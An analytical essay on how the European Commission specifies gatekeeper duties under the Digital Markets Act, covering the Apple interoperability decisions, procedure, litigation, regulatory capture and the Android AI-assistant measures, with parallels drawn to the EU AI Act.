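# Specification Decisions under the EU Digital Markets Act as a Model for AI Compliance

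## What the Digital Markets Act requires and why the details must be worked out

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA) of 2022 places a fixed list of duties on a few very large digital platforms. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces the law and decides which companies it covers, legally termed "gatekeepers". Many of the duties are short and general, so the Commission, the company and outsiders discuss afterwards what they require of a particular phone or search engine. Sometimes the Commission settles the question in a binding "specification decision" addressed to one gatekeeper. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places similarly broad duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, so the DMA's way of working out the details could also be used there.

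The DMA aims to make markets contestable and fair. In the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the first formal assessment of the law, contestability means that other companies can overcome the barriers to a market and challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products. Fairness concerns the terms that a gatekeeper can impose on businesses that have no other practical way to reach their customers. Ordinary competition law deals with abuses one case at a time, usually after the damage is done. The DMA applies in advance, and a company must comply within six months of its designation as a gatekeeper, whether or not anyone has accused it of wrongdoing.

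Designation depends mostly on size. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it offers the same service in at least three member states and has had either an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running. There are seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft. At the time of the April 2026 review, the DMA covered 23 of their services, including Google Search, WhatsApp and Apple's iOS. Cloud services may be added next. PYMNTS's *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation* (2026) reports that the Commission concluded in June that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services belong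 under the DMA. Dobler's *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure im November zu Gatekeepern erklären* (2026) reports that the Commission planned the designations for November. These would add services but no new gatekeepers, since both companies are already on the list.

Article 8(1) sets the general standard. A gatekeeper must comply with its duties and show that its measures are effective in achieving the aims of both the Act and the particular duty. Changing a settings menu is therefore not enough if rivals still cannot compete.

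### One sentence and the engineering behind it

The legislators expected some duties to need more specification than others. They put the more self-contained ones in Article 5, such as the ban on stopping sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. The heading of Article 6 describes its duties as "susceptible of being further specified". Article 6(7) shows why they might need to be. It requires a gatekeeper to give other makers of hardware and services, free of charge, "effective interoperability", which means that their products can use the same functions of a device or operating system as the gatekeeper's own products. The gatekeeper may still take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect the integrity of the system, provided it justifies them. *The carrot of the European Commission's DMA enforcement*, a post on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, describes the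 provision as seemingly straightforward but made up of separate prongs, with different beneficiaries and different features in scope.

If a company wants its smartwatch to work with an iPhone as well as Apple's own watch does, several details must be settled. Must the wearer be able to answer a notification from the watch, or only read it? Does the watch's companion app keep running after the user force-quits it on the phone? The phone can share saved Wi-Fi networks with a watch, but does that include the passwords? When Apple improves a feature for its own watch, how long may other companies have to wait for it?

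The legal text does not settle any of these points. In its questions and answers on the decisions it addressed to Apple in March 2025, the European Commission lists nine iOS features for which it had to settle them. For the Wi-Fi feature alone, Apple must share four items by the end of 2025 (the network's name, whether the network broadcasts that name, the password and the security configuration) and, by June 2026, anything further that it shares with its own devices. For direct links between devices, the Commission specified the version number of the wireless standard. It also answered the smartwatch maker's last question: others get new functions of the listed features as soon as Apple's own products do. According to Wavesblog (2025), a competition law blog, the Commission's reasoning on the scope of Article 6(7) runs to some 54 paragraphs, much of it about what makes a feature "the same"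 and access to it equally effective.

In July 2026, officials applied the same provision to 11 features of Google's Android system that matter to AI services, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page. The provision, which already governed how earbuds pair with a phone, now also governs what a competitor to Google's Gemini assistant can do on an Android phone.

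The Commission could not have answered these questions alone. It can demand data, algorithms and test results, inspect premises and appoint outside experts, but the documents it obtains mostly show how a system works today. It is harder to establish whether a different design would drain the battery or open a security hole, and the people who know most about that work for the gatekeeper. *Vertical interoperability in mobile ecosystems* (2025) explains why this is a problem. Limits on access can reflect real privacy, security or technical constraints, but the owner of a system can also misuse its power over the rules to hold rivals back, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart.

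Leaving the answers to the gatekeeper has the opposite problem, because the gatekeeper has the knowledge but also a commercial interest in the narrowest reading. Outside developers know which functions their products need, and they quickly find out when an interface that should work fails in practice. More detailed legislation would not have helped much either, because phone software changes every year, more often than EU laws do.

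The remaining option is iterative compliance, which means working out the answer in rounds. A company proposes a measure, others comment, and the Commission accepts it or asks for more. They all revisit the measure when the product changes or the measure falls short. *The institutional framework of the Digital Markets Act* (Tzanaki and Nowag, 2026) describes this as flexible means for fixed ends, meaning that the measures that satisfy the duty can change while the duty stays as the legislators wrote it.

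### Four ways of settling what a duty means

The rounds take place through four instruments, which differ a good deal in legal force.

| Instrument | Who starts it | Does it bind the gatekeeper? | Can it lead to a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance report | The gatekeeper, which must file one within six months of designation and update it at least yearly | No. It is the company's own account of its measures | Not in itself |
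| Regulatory dialogue | Either side, though the Commission may decline a gatekeeper's formal request | No | Not in itself, but failed talks can end in non-compliance proceedings |
| Specification decision | The Commission, on its own initiative or at the gatekeeper's request | Yes | Not in itself, but a company that ignores the measures risks one |
| Non-compliance decision | The Commission | Yes. It orders the company to stop the breach | Yes, up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat within eight years |

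The compliance report comes first because the law requires the company to commit itself in writing. The public receives a non-confidential summary, which rivals can check against their own experience. The report settles nothing legally, but Tzanaki and Nowag note that the Commission warns in its template that incomplete or untrue information may affect which companies it decides to pursue.

Regulatory dialogue is the continuing, mostly private conversation between the European Commission and a gatekeeper about whether the gatekeeper's measures are good enough. The Commission calls it the primary method of enforcing the DMA. Its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) credits the dialogue with persuading Alphabet to stop requiring a Gmail address for a Google account, and with a tool, developed with Alphabet and Apple, for moving data between Android phones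 and iPhones. However, the Commission is describing the results of talks it took part in, and it is hard to say how much of this the companies would have done anyway.

In a specification decision, the European Commission orders one gatekeeper to take particular steps to meet a duty in Article 6 or 7. It first opens formal proceedings and takes comments from outsiders on draft measures. It can specify an Article 5 duty only where it suspects the company of circumventing the rules. The Commission does not decide whether the company has broken the law, so the decision carries no fine. Apple received the first two specification decisions in March 2025. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced two more, for Google, in July 2026.

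In a non-compliance decision, unlike a specification decision, the Commission finds a breach. It adopted its first two in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million over its "consent or pay" model, under which Facebook and Instagram users had to either let Meta combine their personal data for advertising or buy a subscription. Both companies went to court. Work on Meta's compliance continued after the decision. In December 2025 Meta announced a further option with less personalised advertising, and the Commission said it would gather evidence on how that option works once it is in place.

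A gatekeeper must comply with its duties once the six months end, and requesting specification does not extend that deadline. The Commission can still impose fines after it adopts a specification decision. A company may therefore already be in breach while it is in amicable talks with the Commission.

### Persuasion first, sanctions in reserve

The theory behind such a ladder is older than the DMA. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion, move to harsher measures only when a company fails to respond, and ease off once it does. They drew this as a pyramid, with advice and negotiation at the broad base, where most of the activity happens, and heavy penalties at the narrow tip. The penalties matter even when the regulator seldom uses them, because a company negotiates differently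 with a regulator that can seriously harm it.

Tzanaki and Nowag apply this pyramid to the DMA and find three layers. The bottom layer is self-compliance, which consists of the annual reports and an internal team of compliance officers. Every gatekeeper must employ such a team, keep it independent of business operations and give it direct access to management. The middle layer is cooperative compliance, which consists of regulatory dialogue and specification decisions. The top layer is enforced compliance, which consists of non-compliance decisions and fines. If a company receives three non-compliance decisions in eight years, the Commission can investigate it for systematic breaches, and may then impose structural remedies or temporarily ban it from certain acquisitions.

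The middle layer is "cooperative" mainly in the sense that a specification decision involves no accusation. The decision is binding, and Apple has asked the EU's General Court to annul both of the decisions addressed to it. Still, the grouping reflects a real distinction, because the Commission can impose a detailed engineering programme without first proving wrongdoing.

Tzanaki and Nowag also expect the top of the pyramid to be used rarely. They argue that the stronger the Commission's powers are, the less it should need them, since gatekeepers will prefer to settle matters early. The record so far fits this only in part. Gatekeepers had to comply from 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened its first non-compliance investigations on 25 March. It did not open its first specification proceedings until September. By April 2026 it had started seven non-compliance proceedings and four specification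 proceedings. These counts leave out the dialogue, which began before March 2024 and leaves few public traces, so the base of the pyramid may well be as broad as the theory predicts. But the Commission did not treat specification as a step it had to try before threatening a fine, and the DMA does not require it to use its powers in that order.

The Commission has also eased enforcement after a company made changes. In one of its March 2024 investigations, it examined whether Apple let iPhone users easily remove Apple's apps and choose another browser. Apple improved the browser choice screen and made more of its apps removable, and in April 2025 the Commission closed the case without finding a breach. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, but Apple made the concessions after the Commission had opened a case that could end in a fine, so they are weak evidence of what talk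 alone can achieve.

This flexibility gives the Commission a lot of discretion. Tzanaki and Nowag find few clear limits on how it chooses between instruments. They warn that informal talks, which no court reviews, could push a company into doing more than the law requires, or could lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to favor the interests of the firms it oversees.

### The AI Act's broad duties

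The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025 and raise the same kind of question. Every provider of such a model must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and carries no "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this category. "Assess and mitigate" is about as vague as "effective interoperability". It does not specify which dangerous abilities a developer must test for, how hard to try to draw them out, or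 how much risk may remain at release. As with the iPhone, the company that built the product knows the most about it and stands to gain from a lenient answer. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can use a Code of Practice from July 2025 that fills in some of the detail, but providers do not have to follow it.

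## How the Commission specifies what a company must do

Article 8 of the DMA sets out the procedure for a specification decision. The Commission first used it in two Apple cases, which ran in parallel from September 2024 to March 2025. One concerned nine iOS features that smartwatches, headphones, TVs and other connected devices rely on. The other concerned how developers ask Apple for access to iPhone and iPad features.

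### Opening a case

Under the Act, only the Commission can open a specification proceeding. It can do so on its own initiative or when a gatekeeper asks whether its existing or planned measures are effective. The proceeding can cover the duties in Article 6 and Article 7, the latter of which requires messaging services such as WhatsApp to work with competing services. A gatekeeper that makes a request must explain its measures in writing and supply a version without business secrets, which the Commission may share with rivals, developers, consumer groups and other interested third parties. The Commission may refuse the request, but it must treat gatekeepers equally.

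Anyone may report a gatekeeper's conduct, but third parties have no right to start a case, and the Commission need not follow up on reports. ARTICLE 19's *Complaint against Apple* (2025), for example, urged the Commission to fine Apple in a pending case about its terms for app developers and to start a specification procedure on how Apple controls the distribution of software.

The Commission opened both Apple cases on its own initiative, after long informal talks. Feasey, Monti and de Streel, in *The Anatomy of the DMA Process*, report that the Commission held more than ten meetings about the request process and asked for monthly reports before opening a formal proceeding. They infer from the decisions that it did so because of the economic importance of connected devices, the many requests Apple had already received, the prospect of prolonged talks, and the hope that the result would help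 with Apple's other interoperability duties. They also think it is too early to say what will usually lead the Commission to specify. Gatekeepers complained to them that the Commission gave little warning before it escalated, but a company that knows exactly when talks will end can delay its changes until just before then.

The Commission could have opened a non-compliance case instead. In such a case, it need only try to finish within 12 months and may choose whether to consult third parties. In a specification proceeding, it has six months and must publish its draft measures for comment. As Feasey and colleagues note, the two non-compliance decisions of April 2025 explain only in general terms what each company should do next, while the specification decisions contain detailed instructions. Feasey and colleagues suggest that the Commission may be reserving specification for duties whose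 meaning is reasonably in doubt, and non-compliance cases for duties it thinks are already clear.

### Six months from opening to decision

The Commission opened both cases on 19 September 2024. In its announcement, it described this as formalising its regulatory dialogue with Apple. Under Article 8(5), it then had three months to send Apple its preliminary findings, including the measures it was considering. It sent them on 18 December, one day before the deadline.

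On the same day, the European Commission published a summary of each case and the draft measures, as Article 8(6) requires. In *For public consultation in case DMA.100203* (2024), it asked third parties whether the measures for connected devices were effective, complete and feasible, and whether the deadlines made sense. They had until 9 January 2025 to respond, which left about three weeks, including Christmas and New Year. The Commission still received 63 contributions on connected devices and passed all of them to Apple, according to its *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025).

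Commenters had to leave out anything confidential because, the European Commission explained, it could rely only on non-confidential submissions in its reasoning and had to make the comments available to Apple. This protects Apple's right to answer the evidence against it, but it also means that Apple will read what a small headphone maker says it needs from the iPhone.

Apple replied on 20 January 2025. Under Article 34, a gatekeeper must have at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the Commission may base its decision only on findings that the gatekeeper could comment on. The gatekeeper may also consult the Commission's file, except for confidential information and internal documents.

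The draft decision then goes to the Digital Markets Advisory Committee, which consists of member state representatives. The committee's opinion does not bind the Commission. The committee gave a positive opinion on the connected-devices decision on 18 March 2025, and the Commission adopted both decisions the next day, exactly six months after opening the cases.

Under Article 8(7), the measures must meet the effectiveness standard that Article 8(1) sets for a gatekeeper's own measures and be proportionate in the circumstances of that gatekeeper and service. For the duties on search data and terms of access, Article 8(8) adds a check that the measures leave no imbalance between the gatekeeper and its business users. In the connected-devices decision, effectiveness also means that users of other companies' products must not face more cumbersome settings or more steps than users of Apple's.

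Staggering the deadlines is one way the Commission keeps the burden proportionate. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* gives a date for each feature. Apple had until the end of 2025 to lift its restrictions on the iPhone's NFC chip, the short-range radio that an app can use to load payment details onto a ring or bracelet. It has until 1 June 2027 for one part of automatic audio switching, which connects headphones to whichever device is playing.

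### Notifications on another company's watch

Before the decision, only an Apple Watch could show iPhone notifications with images, attachments and an app's own icon, or let the wearer reply. Only Apple Watch owners could choose which apps' notifications reached the watch. According to BGR, a technology site, the creator of the Pebble smartwatch had raised the problem when he announced two new models.

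The Commission turned the general duty in Article 6(7) into a measure requiring Apple to give other companies' devices access to the same notification functions that the Apple Watch has. Apple had to release a test version by the end of 2025, which could leave out some functions, such as choosing in the watch's companion app which notifications each device shows. All the functions had to be ready by 1 June 2026.

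That is more than two years after Apple's duties began to apply. In the decision, as quoted by Feasey and colleagues, the Commission wrote that Apple "could have and should have started working" on the feature earlier. It still gave Apple the time, which supports many developers' complaint that compliance comes late. But a rushed interface would have been of little use to developers, and a decision that does not find a breach is an awkward place to punish a company for past delay.

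Apple delivered a test version on time. In its annual report of 21 May 2026, the European Commission records that developers could test the improved notifications from 15 December 2025, in the beta of iOS 26.3. They could also test a simpler way of pairing devices by holding them near the phone. The report came out eleven days before the June deadline, so it confirms the test version but not the release to users.

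### Accepting Apple's design, with conditions

The request-process case raised the more basic question of whether a gatekeeper should build a feature so that other companies can use it from the start, which the Commission calls interoperability by design, or wait until a developer asks. Apple chose to wait for requests. It would assess each one, draw up a tentative plan and then develop a solution. Wolters Kluwer points out that Apple alone decided whether a request fell under Article 6(7) and whether a solution was feasible. Kirkwood (2026) writes in *Civil Society Role Grows in EU's DMA Case Against Apple* that developers could not see in advance which features they might ask for, and that Apple did not promise an answer by any particular date.

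In its opening decision, the Commission objected that this request-based system leaves the gatekeeper in control of "whether, when and how interoperability will be provided", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Interoperability by Design or Denial*. The Commission's preliminary findings referred to the system's "inherent limitations and risks".

The Commission still accepted Apple's request-based system. According to Feasey and colleagues, it would have preferred interoperability by design, which saves developers from having to ask, but decided to make Apple's process fast, transparent and predictable. They take this as a sign that the Commission may have its own idea of compliance and still allow an alternative that works equally well. As Wavesblog explains, the acceptance covers only features that existed when the Commission adopted the decision, and only if Apple meets all the conditions. For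 newer features, the Commission expects Apple to build in interoperability by default.

Some of the draft's supporters thought the Commission had conceded too much. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that promotes software anyone may use and modify, had backed the draft in the consultation, but FSFE (2025) found the obligations in the final version less stringent. The charity campaigns for strict rules, so it was likely to notice every concession, but its account suggests that the text changed in Apple's favor between December and March.

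The conditions are still very specific. They give each stage of a request a time limit:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Apple decides whether a request is eligible | 20 working days |
| Apple sends the developer a project plan | 40 working days |
| The developer comments on the plan, and Apple responds | 5 working days, then 5 to 10 |
| Apple develops the solution | 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on complexity |
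| Apple releases it in an iOS or iPadOS update | At most 24 months in total |
| The developer appeals a rejection to Apple's internal review board | 15 working days to appeal, 30 for the board to decide |
| An independent expert attempts conciliation | 3 months |

The expert's recommendation binds the two sides only if both accept it, and Apple pays the costs for small and medium-sized companies. Most of these conditions had to be in place by 20 May 2025, and the dispute procedures by 21 July.

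The other conditions address ways a formal request process could still fail developers in practice. A developer who does not know how Apple's own products use a feature cannot request it properly, so Apple must answer technical queries and share the answers with all developers. A developer's request may reveal its product plans, so Apple must keep the information from the teams that make its own devices and services. Because Apple could withdraw an interface after a company has built a product on it, Apple must give notice and keep supporting the old interface for at least three major releases.

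Such detail makes it much easier to tell whether Apple has complied. It also becomes outdated quickly and leaves the company less room to find a better solution. The Commission tried to allow for this in places. For fast direct Wi-Fi links between devices, for example, it required version 4.0 of the Wi-Fi Aware standard in iOS 26, and version 5.0 within nine months of its release.

### After the decision

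Apple must report on how it carries out the measures for connected devices. For the request process, Feasey and colleagues note that the decision provides for audits and a report with performance indicators. The European Commission's indicators include the number of requests, their status, the average processing time and the outcome of disputes. Apple must publish the figures every year and justify each rejection to the Commission.

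The Commission can also adjust what it has ordered. It can waive a measure that Apple is unable to implement, and Wavesblog reports that the Commission will assess the effects of the request-process measures within two years. Article 8(9) allows the Commission to reopen a case, on its own initiative or at a gatekeeper's request, if the facts have materially changed, if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the measures prove ineffective. The last ground matters most for iterative compliance, because it lets the Commission correct its own mistakes without accusing the company of wrongdoing.

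Apple has set up a public tracker of requests, as the decision requires. In the version updated to 15 August 2025, ten of the first twelve requests were closed, including requests from Microsoft and Meta, and two had reached "Phase III" (Apple, 2025). A request may be closed without being refused, for example because the developer withdrew it or found another solution. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the status alone about whether the process works, and need to know how each request ended.

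If Apple ignores a specified measure, the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision by showing only that Apple has not carried out the measure. It can fine Apple and also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

### Apple's objections and the court cases

The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) presented the decisions as assistance to Apple. Apple objected the same day, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025), which also reports the Commission's response that it was "simply implementing the law" and giving certainty to both Apple and developers.

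Apple challenged the two decisions at the General Court in late May 2025. Case T-354/25 concerns connected devices, and Case T-359/25 concerns the request process. According to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) and Kirkwood, Apple argues that Article 6(7) itself violates the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and is disproportionate. It also argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and made errors over particular measures, including those on Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing, and the time limits for requests.

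The Commission had answered some of this in the request-process decision. It noted that the Act expressly leaves Articles 6 and 7 open to further specification. Apple had complained that the proceedings were unpredictable, and the Commission replied that the right measures depend on the gatekeeper. Apple runs a largely closed system and had taken no "proactive steps" to open it, so the Commission had to make sure the request process was fair. On intellectual property, it found that none of the measures would let developers copy Apple's technology or see its source code.

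Apple's argument about the Commission's powers matters most for specification as a method. EU law allows the Commission to implement legislation but not to add to it, and the more detailed a decision is, the more it can look like an addition. Article 8(2) is an obstacle for Apple because it expressly allows the Commission to specify measures. Apple may have a better chance of challenging individual measures, if it can show that "effective interoperability" does not require, say, a fixed limit on development time.

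The General Court has already rejected one challenge to Article 6(7), without deciding whether the provision is lawful. Apple had raised the same Charter argument against its designation as a gatekeeper. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) of 8 July held the argument inadmissible in that case because the designation does not rest on Article 6(7). The court added that a gatekeeper can raise the argument against a specification decision. Apple has done so in its two newer cases, so Crofts (2026), in *EU's gatekeeper law survives 'illegality' attack; Apple will get another swing*, expects the question to return soon. A win for Apple on this point would also threaten the Commission's Android decision for Google, which applies the same provision.

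Both newer cases were pending in May 2026. That month the court allowed FSFE to intervene in T-359/25 in support of the Commission, and FSFE's *DMA* (2026) mentions several industry interveners on the other side. A timeline on FSFE's *DMA* litigation page extends past the July judgment and still lists T-359/25 as ongoing. The lawsuits do not suspend the decisions, and the Commission reports that Apple is carrying out the measures in successive iOS updates.

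### Why gatekeepers do not ask for a specification

In interviews that ended in February 2025, gatekeepers told Feasey and colleagues that the Commission gave them too little guidance. But none had used its right to request a specification by then, and all those interviewed preferred informal talks.

The researchers offer several explanations. Companies may expect a refusal, since the Commission has no obvious reason to commit itself on request if it will not do so in private talks. They may fear that a formal request would look like a breakdown of those talks. They may also expect a more lenient reading in private, where no six-month deadline applies. Unlike private talks, a published decision puts the Commission's expectations on record, so the Commission may feel bound to act if the company falls short of them. The Apple decisions probably made requests even less attractive because their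 instructions and reporting duties were so detailed.

A company that asks the Commission to specify what it must do gets little in return under the Act, since Article 8(4) preserves the Commission's power to fine it. The main benefit may be tactical, because a company whose request was refused would have better grounds to complain of unfair treatment if the Commission later opened a non-compliance case on the same point.

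There is no sign that this has changed. The European Commission's account of its specification work in 2025 mentions no request from a gatekeeper. But Article 8 does not oblige the Commission to publish requests it declines, so one could have gone unreported.

The July 2026 judgment gave companies one new reason to ask the Commission to review their measures. The General Court of the European Union observed that if a gatekeeper submits its measures and the Commission finds them insufficient and specifies others, the gatekeeper may challenge the underlying duty in court without having been found in breach. This would help a company that wants to contest the law itself. Apple wants to do so, but it already has two decisions to challenge.

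## Workshops, private talks and the risk of regulatory capture

Gatekeepers prefer private talks to formal specification, so they and the Commission work out much of what the DMA requires in practice out of public view. Rivals, developers and consumer groups learn about it mainly from compliance reports, consultations on draft measures, and the Commission's public workshops on each gatekeeper's compliance.

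### The compliance workshops

The Commission held the first round of workshops in March 2024, when the gatekeepers published their first compliance reports. It held one that October for Booking, which became a gatekeeper later than the others, and six more in June and July 2025 for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. At each workshop, the gatekeeper presents its measures and takes questions while the Commission moderates. The 2025 workshops lasted between half a day and a full day and included sessions on AI, and the recordings are online. The Commission counts 1,800 registrations across the six 2025 workshops in the staff document accompanying its 2026 review. About 500 people attended Apple's, according to Feasey and colleagues.

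Business users, consumer organisations, civil society groups and national authorities attend the workshops. Anyone may attend, including groups funded by a gatekeeper, which can use up the time with friendly questions. The European Commission notes in its annual report on 2025 that, after discussions with civil society representatives, it added transparency measures on participants' ties to gatekeepers. Disclosing these ties helps the audience judge a question, but funded groups can still ask friendly ones.

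The DMA does not require these workshops, but the Commission plans to keep holding them every year. Some national competition authorities praised them as an unbureaucratic way to bring the two sides together. But participants complained of evasive or incomplete answers, especially about how the measures work in practice. A gatekeeper can be fined for giving misleading answers to a formal information request, but it risks little more than embarrassment if it dodges a question at a workshop.

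### Twenty-one interviews

The best evidence on how those involved see the private talks comes from Feasey and colleagues. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they interviewed three gatekeepers, 14 business users, two civil society organisations and two regulatory bodies for about an hour each.

About half of the interviewees who commented on the March 2024 workshops found them useful because they forced the gatekeeper to explain itself, while the other half saw too little room for constructive discussion. Nobody thought the workshops had significantly affected what gatekeepers did. Most business users and one gatekeeper felt that the Commission did not know what it wanted from the workshops and was reluctant to steer them. The interviews ended before the 2025 round, so they cannot show whether the later workshops went better.

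Business users welcomed the Commission's willingness to talk, but some described a "black box" in which they answered its questions, often guessing at why it was asking, and then heard nothing about what it had done with the answers. Some, but not all, could trace their input in a gatekeeper's later changes. Few dealt with gatekeepers often, and those who did mostly met account managers who were there to announce decisions. The Commission therefore acts as a go-between, and a developer's argument reaches Apple's or Google's engineers only if the Commission understands it and passes it on.

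Publishing everything would create a different problem, because many business users depend on the gatekeeper they are complaining about and some fear retaliation. In the Commission's review, some respondents wanted to know which outsiders inform the talks, while others worried about the consequences of being named. The Commission's whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports, received 152 submissions in about two years, and several triggered or added to investigations.

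The sample is small and includes only three of the seven gatekeepers and two civil society groups. All three researchers are affiliated with the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank that receives money from gatekeepers, other technology companies and national regulators. *DMA@2* (de Streel, Bourreau and colleagues, 2026), a later CERRE book, lists Amazon, Apple and Google among the members that supported it, alongside DuckDuckGo, Mozilla and the Dutch and French regulators. Both works carry a statement of academic independence. Gatekeepers would welcome the interview study's call for clearer guidance from the Commission, so a reader might discount that part. Gatekeepers have less to gain from the finding that outsiders are told little, and the Commission heard much the same in its own public consultation.

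### Capture and what resembles it

Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect, but it is not itself capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) defines capture as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Establishing capture therefore requires evidence of a pattern, a loss to the public, and the industry's deliberate role in causing it. Capture does not require bribery, since an official who talks to a company's engineers every week and to its critics twice a year may come to see the problem as the company does.

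A regulator that is learning from a company can look exactly like a captured one from outside. Suppose the Commission drafts a strict measure, Google's engineers explain that it would let any app listen through the microphone unnoticed, and the Commission softens it. If the engineers are right, the public is better off. The change reflects learning rather than capture if their reason holds up when someone with no stake in the answer checks it.

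Delay is easier to distinguish from capture, because the company gains time without changing the regulator's view of its duty. When the Commission gave Apple until June 2026 to open up iPhone notifications, rivals lost months, but the Commission did not adopt Apple's reading of the law. But if a regulator always grants more time, the company gets much of what capture would have given it.

Rivals can also influence a regulator. In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act (DMA) decision*, Walker, Google's president of global affairs, blames "a small group of self-serving complainants" for a different DMA decision that he says makes Google's products worse. Google has an interest in saying this, but the concern is reasonable. Some of the people Feasey and colleagues interviewed thought that the volume of complaints and lobbying affected which cases the Commission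 took up. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture does not cover this, because the rivals are not the regulated companies, but the public could lose out in much the same way. The problem is hard to judge under the DMA because the law is partly meant to help rivals, so a decision that pleases them may be what the legislators intended.

### A seat for public interest groups

Ayres and Braithwaite, whose enforcement pyramid underlies the DMA's mix of persuasion and sanctions, recognized that their approach carried a risk of capture. Repeated dealings and wide discretion can help a regulator and a company build trust, but they also make capture easier. Their remedy was "tripartism", which gives public interest groups a formal role in the process. Such a group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same right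 as the regulator to take the company to court.

The DMA gives outsiders only part of this. They see public summaries instead of the file. They can comment on draft measures but have no right to attend the technical meetings where the Commission and the gatekeeper discuss changes. They can complain to the Commission, with no assurance that it will act, or sue in national courts, though the Commission describes such private lawsuits as still at an early stage. According to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, Google could read every contribution to that case, but the Commission would not publish them. Outsiders could read only the contributions that respondents chose to post themselves, as Apple did, and as the Washington think tank ITIF did with its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for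 Interoperability* (2026).

Tripartism faces serious objections. A company may say less in front of people it does not trust, and some of what the regulator needs to know, such as an unfixed security hole, should stay secret. Few charities can afford engineers who could follow months of meetings about Android. A zealous group might block a sensible compromise, and a company might capture the group too, perhaps by funding it. To guard against such capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the seat if its holder becomes too lenient, but this works only where several capable groups want it.

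A more modest version may suit the DMA better. Some of the people Feasey and colleagues interviewed wanted more meetings between the Commission, gatekeepers and selected business users. Most thought that the Commission would have to lead and that the choice of guests should depend on the purpose of the meeting. The researchers suggest that all sides could have agreed in advance on how to test designs for the screens on which users choose a browser, instead of arguing about each version after its release. Some interviewees feared that gatekeepers would exploit disagreements among business users to cause delay. De Streel and colleagues also favor standing forums, but warn that they could slow decisions and hold back innovation if everyone has to agree. Neither proposal would fully replace tripartism, because business users have commercial interests of their own.

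### How the Android decision changed

The specification decision on Google's Android system is a good test because the Commission published both its draft of April 2026 and its final measures of July. The Commission wants other companies' AI assistants to have the same access to Android phones as Google's Gemini. Users should be able to call up a rival assistant by voice, let it read the screen and have it order food through another app.

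The Commission counts 11 features in the final decision. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis by the competition law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez, counts 12, down from 13 in the draft. The counts seem to differ because she lists access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, separately, while the Commission includes it in a broader feature for carrying out tasks inside apps. The feature dropped from the draft would have let any app contribute to Android's proactive suggestions, though rival assistants can still offer their own.

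Other changes affected the measures that stayed in:

| | Draft, April 2026 | Final decision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to five sensitive features | No certification | Google may require certification |
| Deadline | Early 2027 | 1 August 2027, or 1 August 2028 for letting several assistants listen for their wake words at once |
| Public versions of progress reports | Five kinds of report, each published when due | One kind supplied when due, the others only if the Commission asks |
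| Technical interfaces | Google must create or open particular interfaces for several features | For some of these, Google must provide the function but can choose how |

The five features let an assistant search data that apps store on the phone, offer help based on what the user is doing, carry out tasks through connections to other apps, operate apps by imitating the user, and change system settings. Ribera Martínez points out that these are among the abilities that matter most to a competitor. Google will write the eligibility criteria, which must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. It must publish a draft for consultation by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. Each applicant must get an answer within four weeks. Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, but Google approves those bodies and appoints the one that hears appeals. Google may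 also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users.

Ribera Martínez's main objection is that the Commission had rejected this kind of control a year earlier. In its decision on Apple's connected devices, the Commission wrote that the choice of who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also held that the legislators had allowed measures to protect system integrity but had declined to accept cybersecurity and data protection as separate justifications. The decision added that a gatekeeper may not treat third parties as untrustworthy merely because they are third parties. For Android, applicants may have to show that they keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and that their assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The Commission would probably find such a judgement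 harder to check than whether an interface works.

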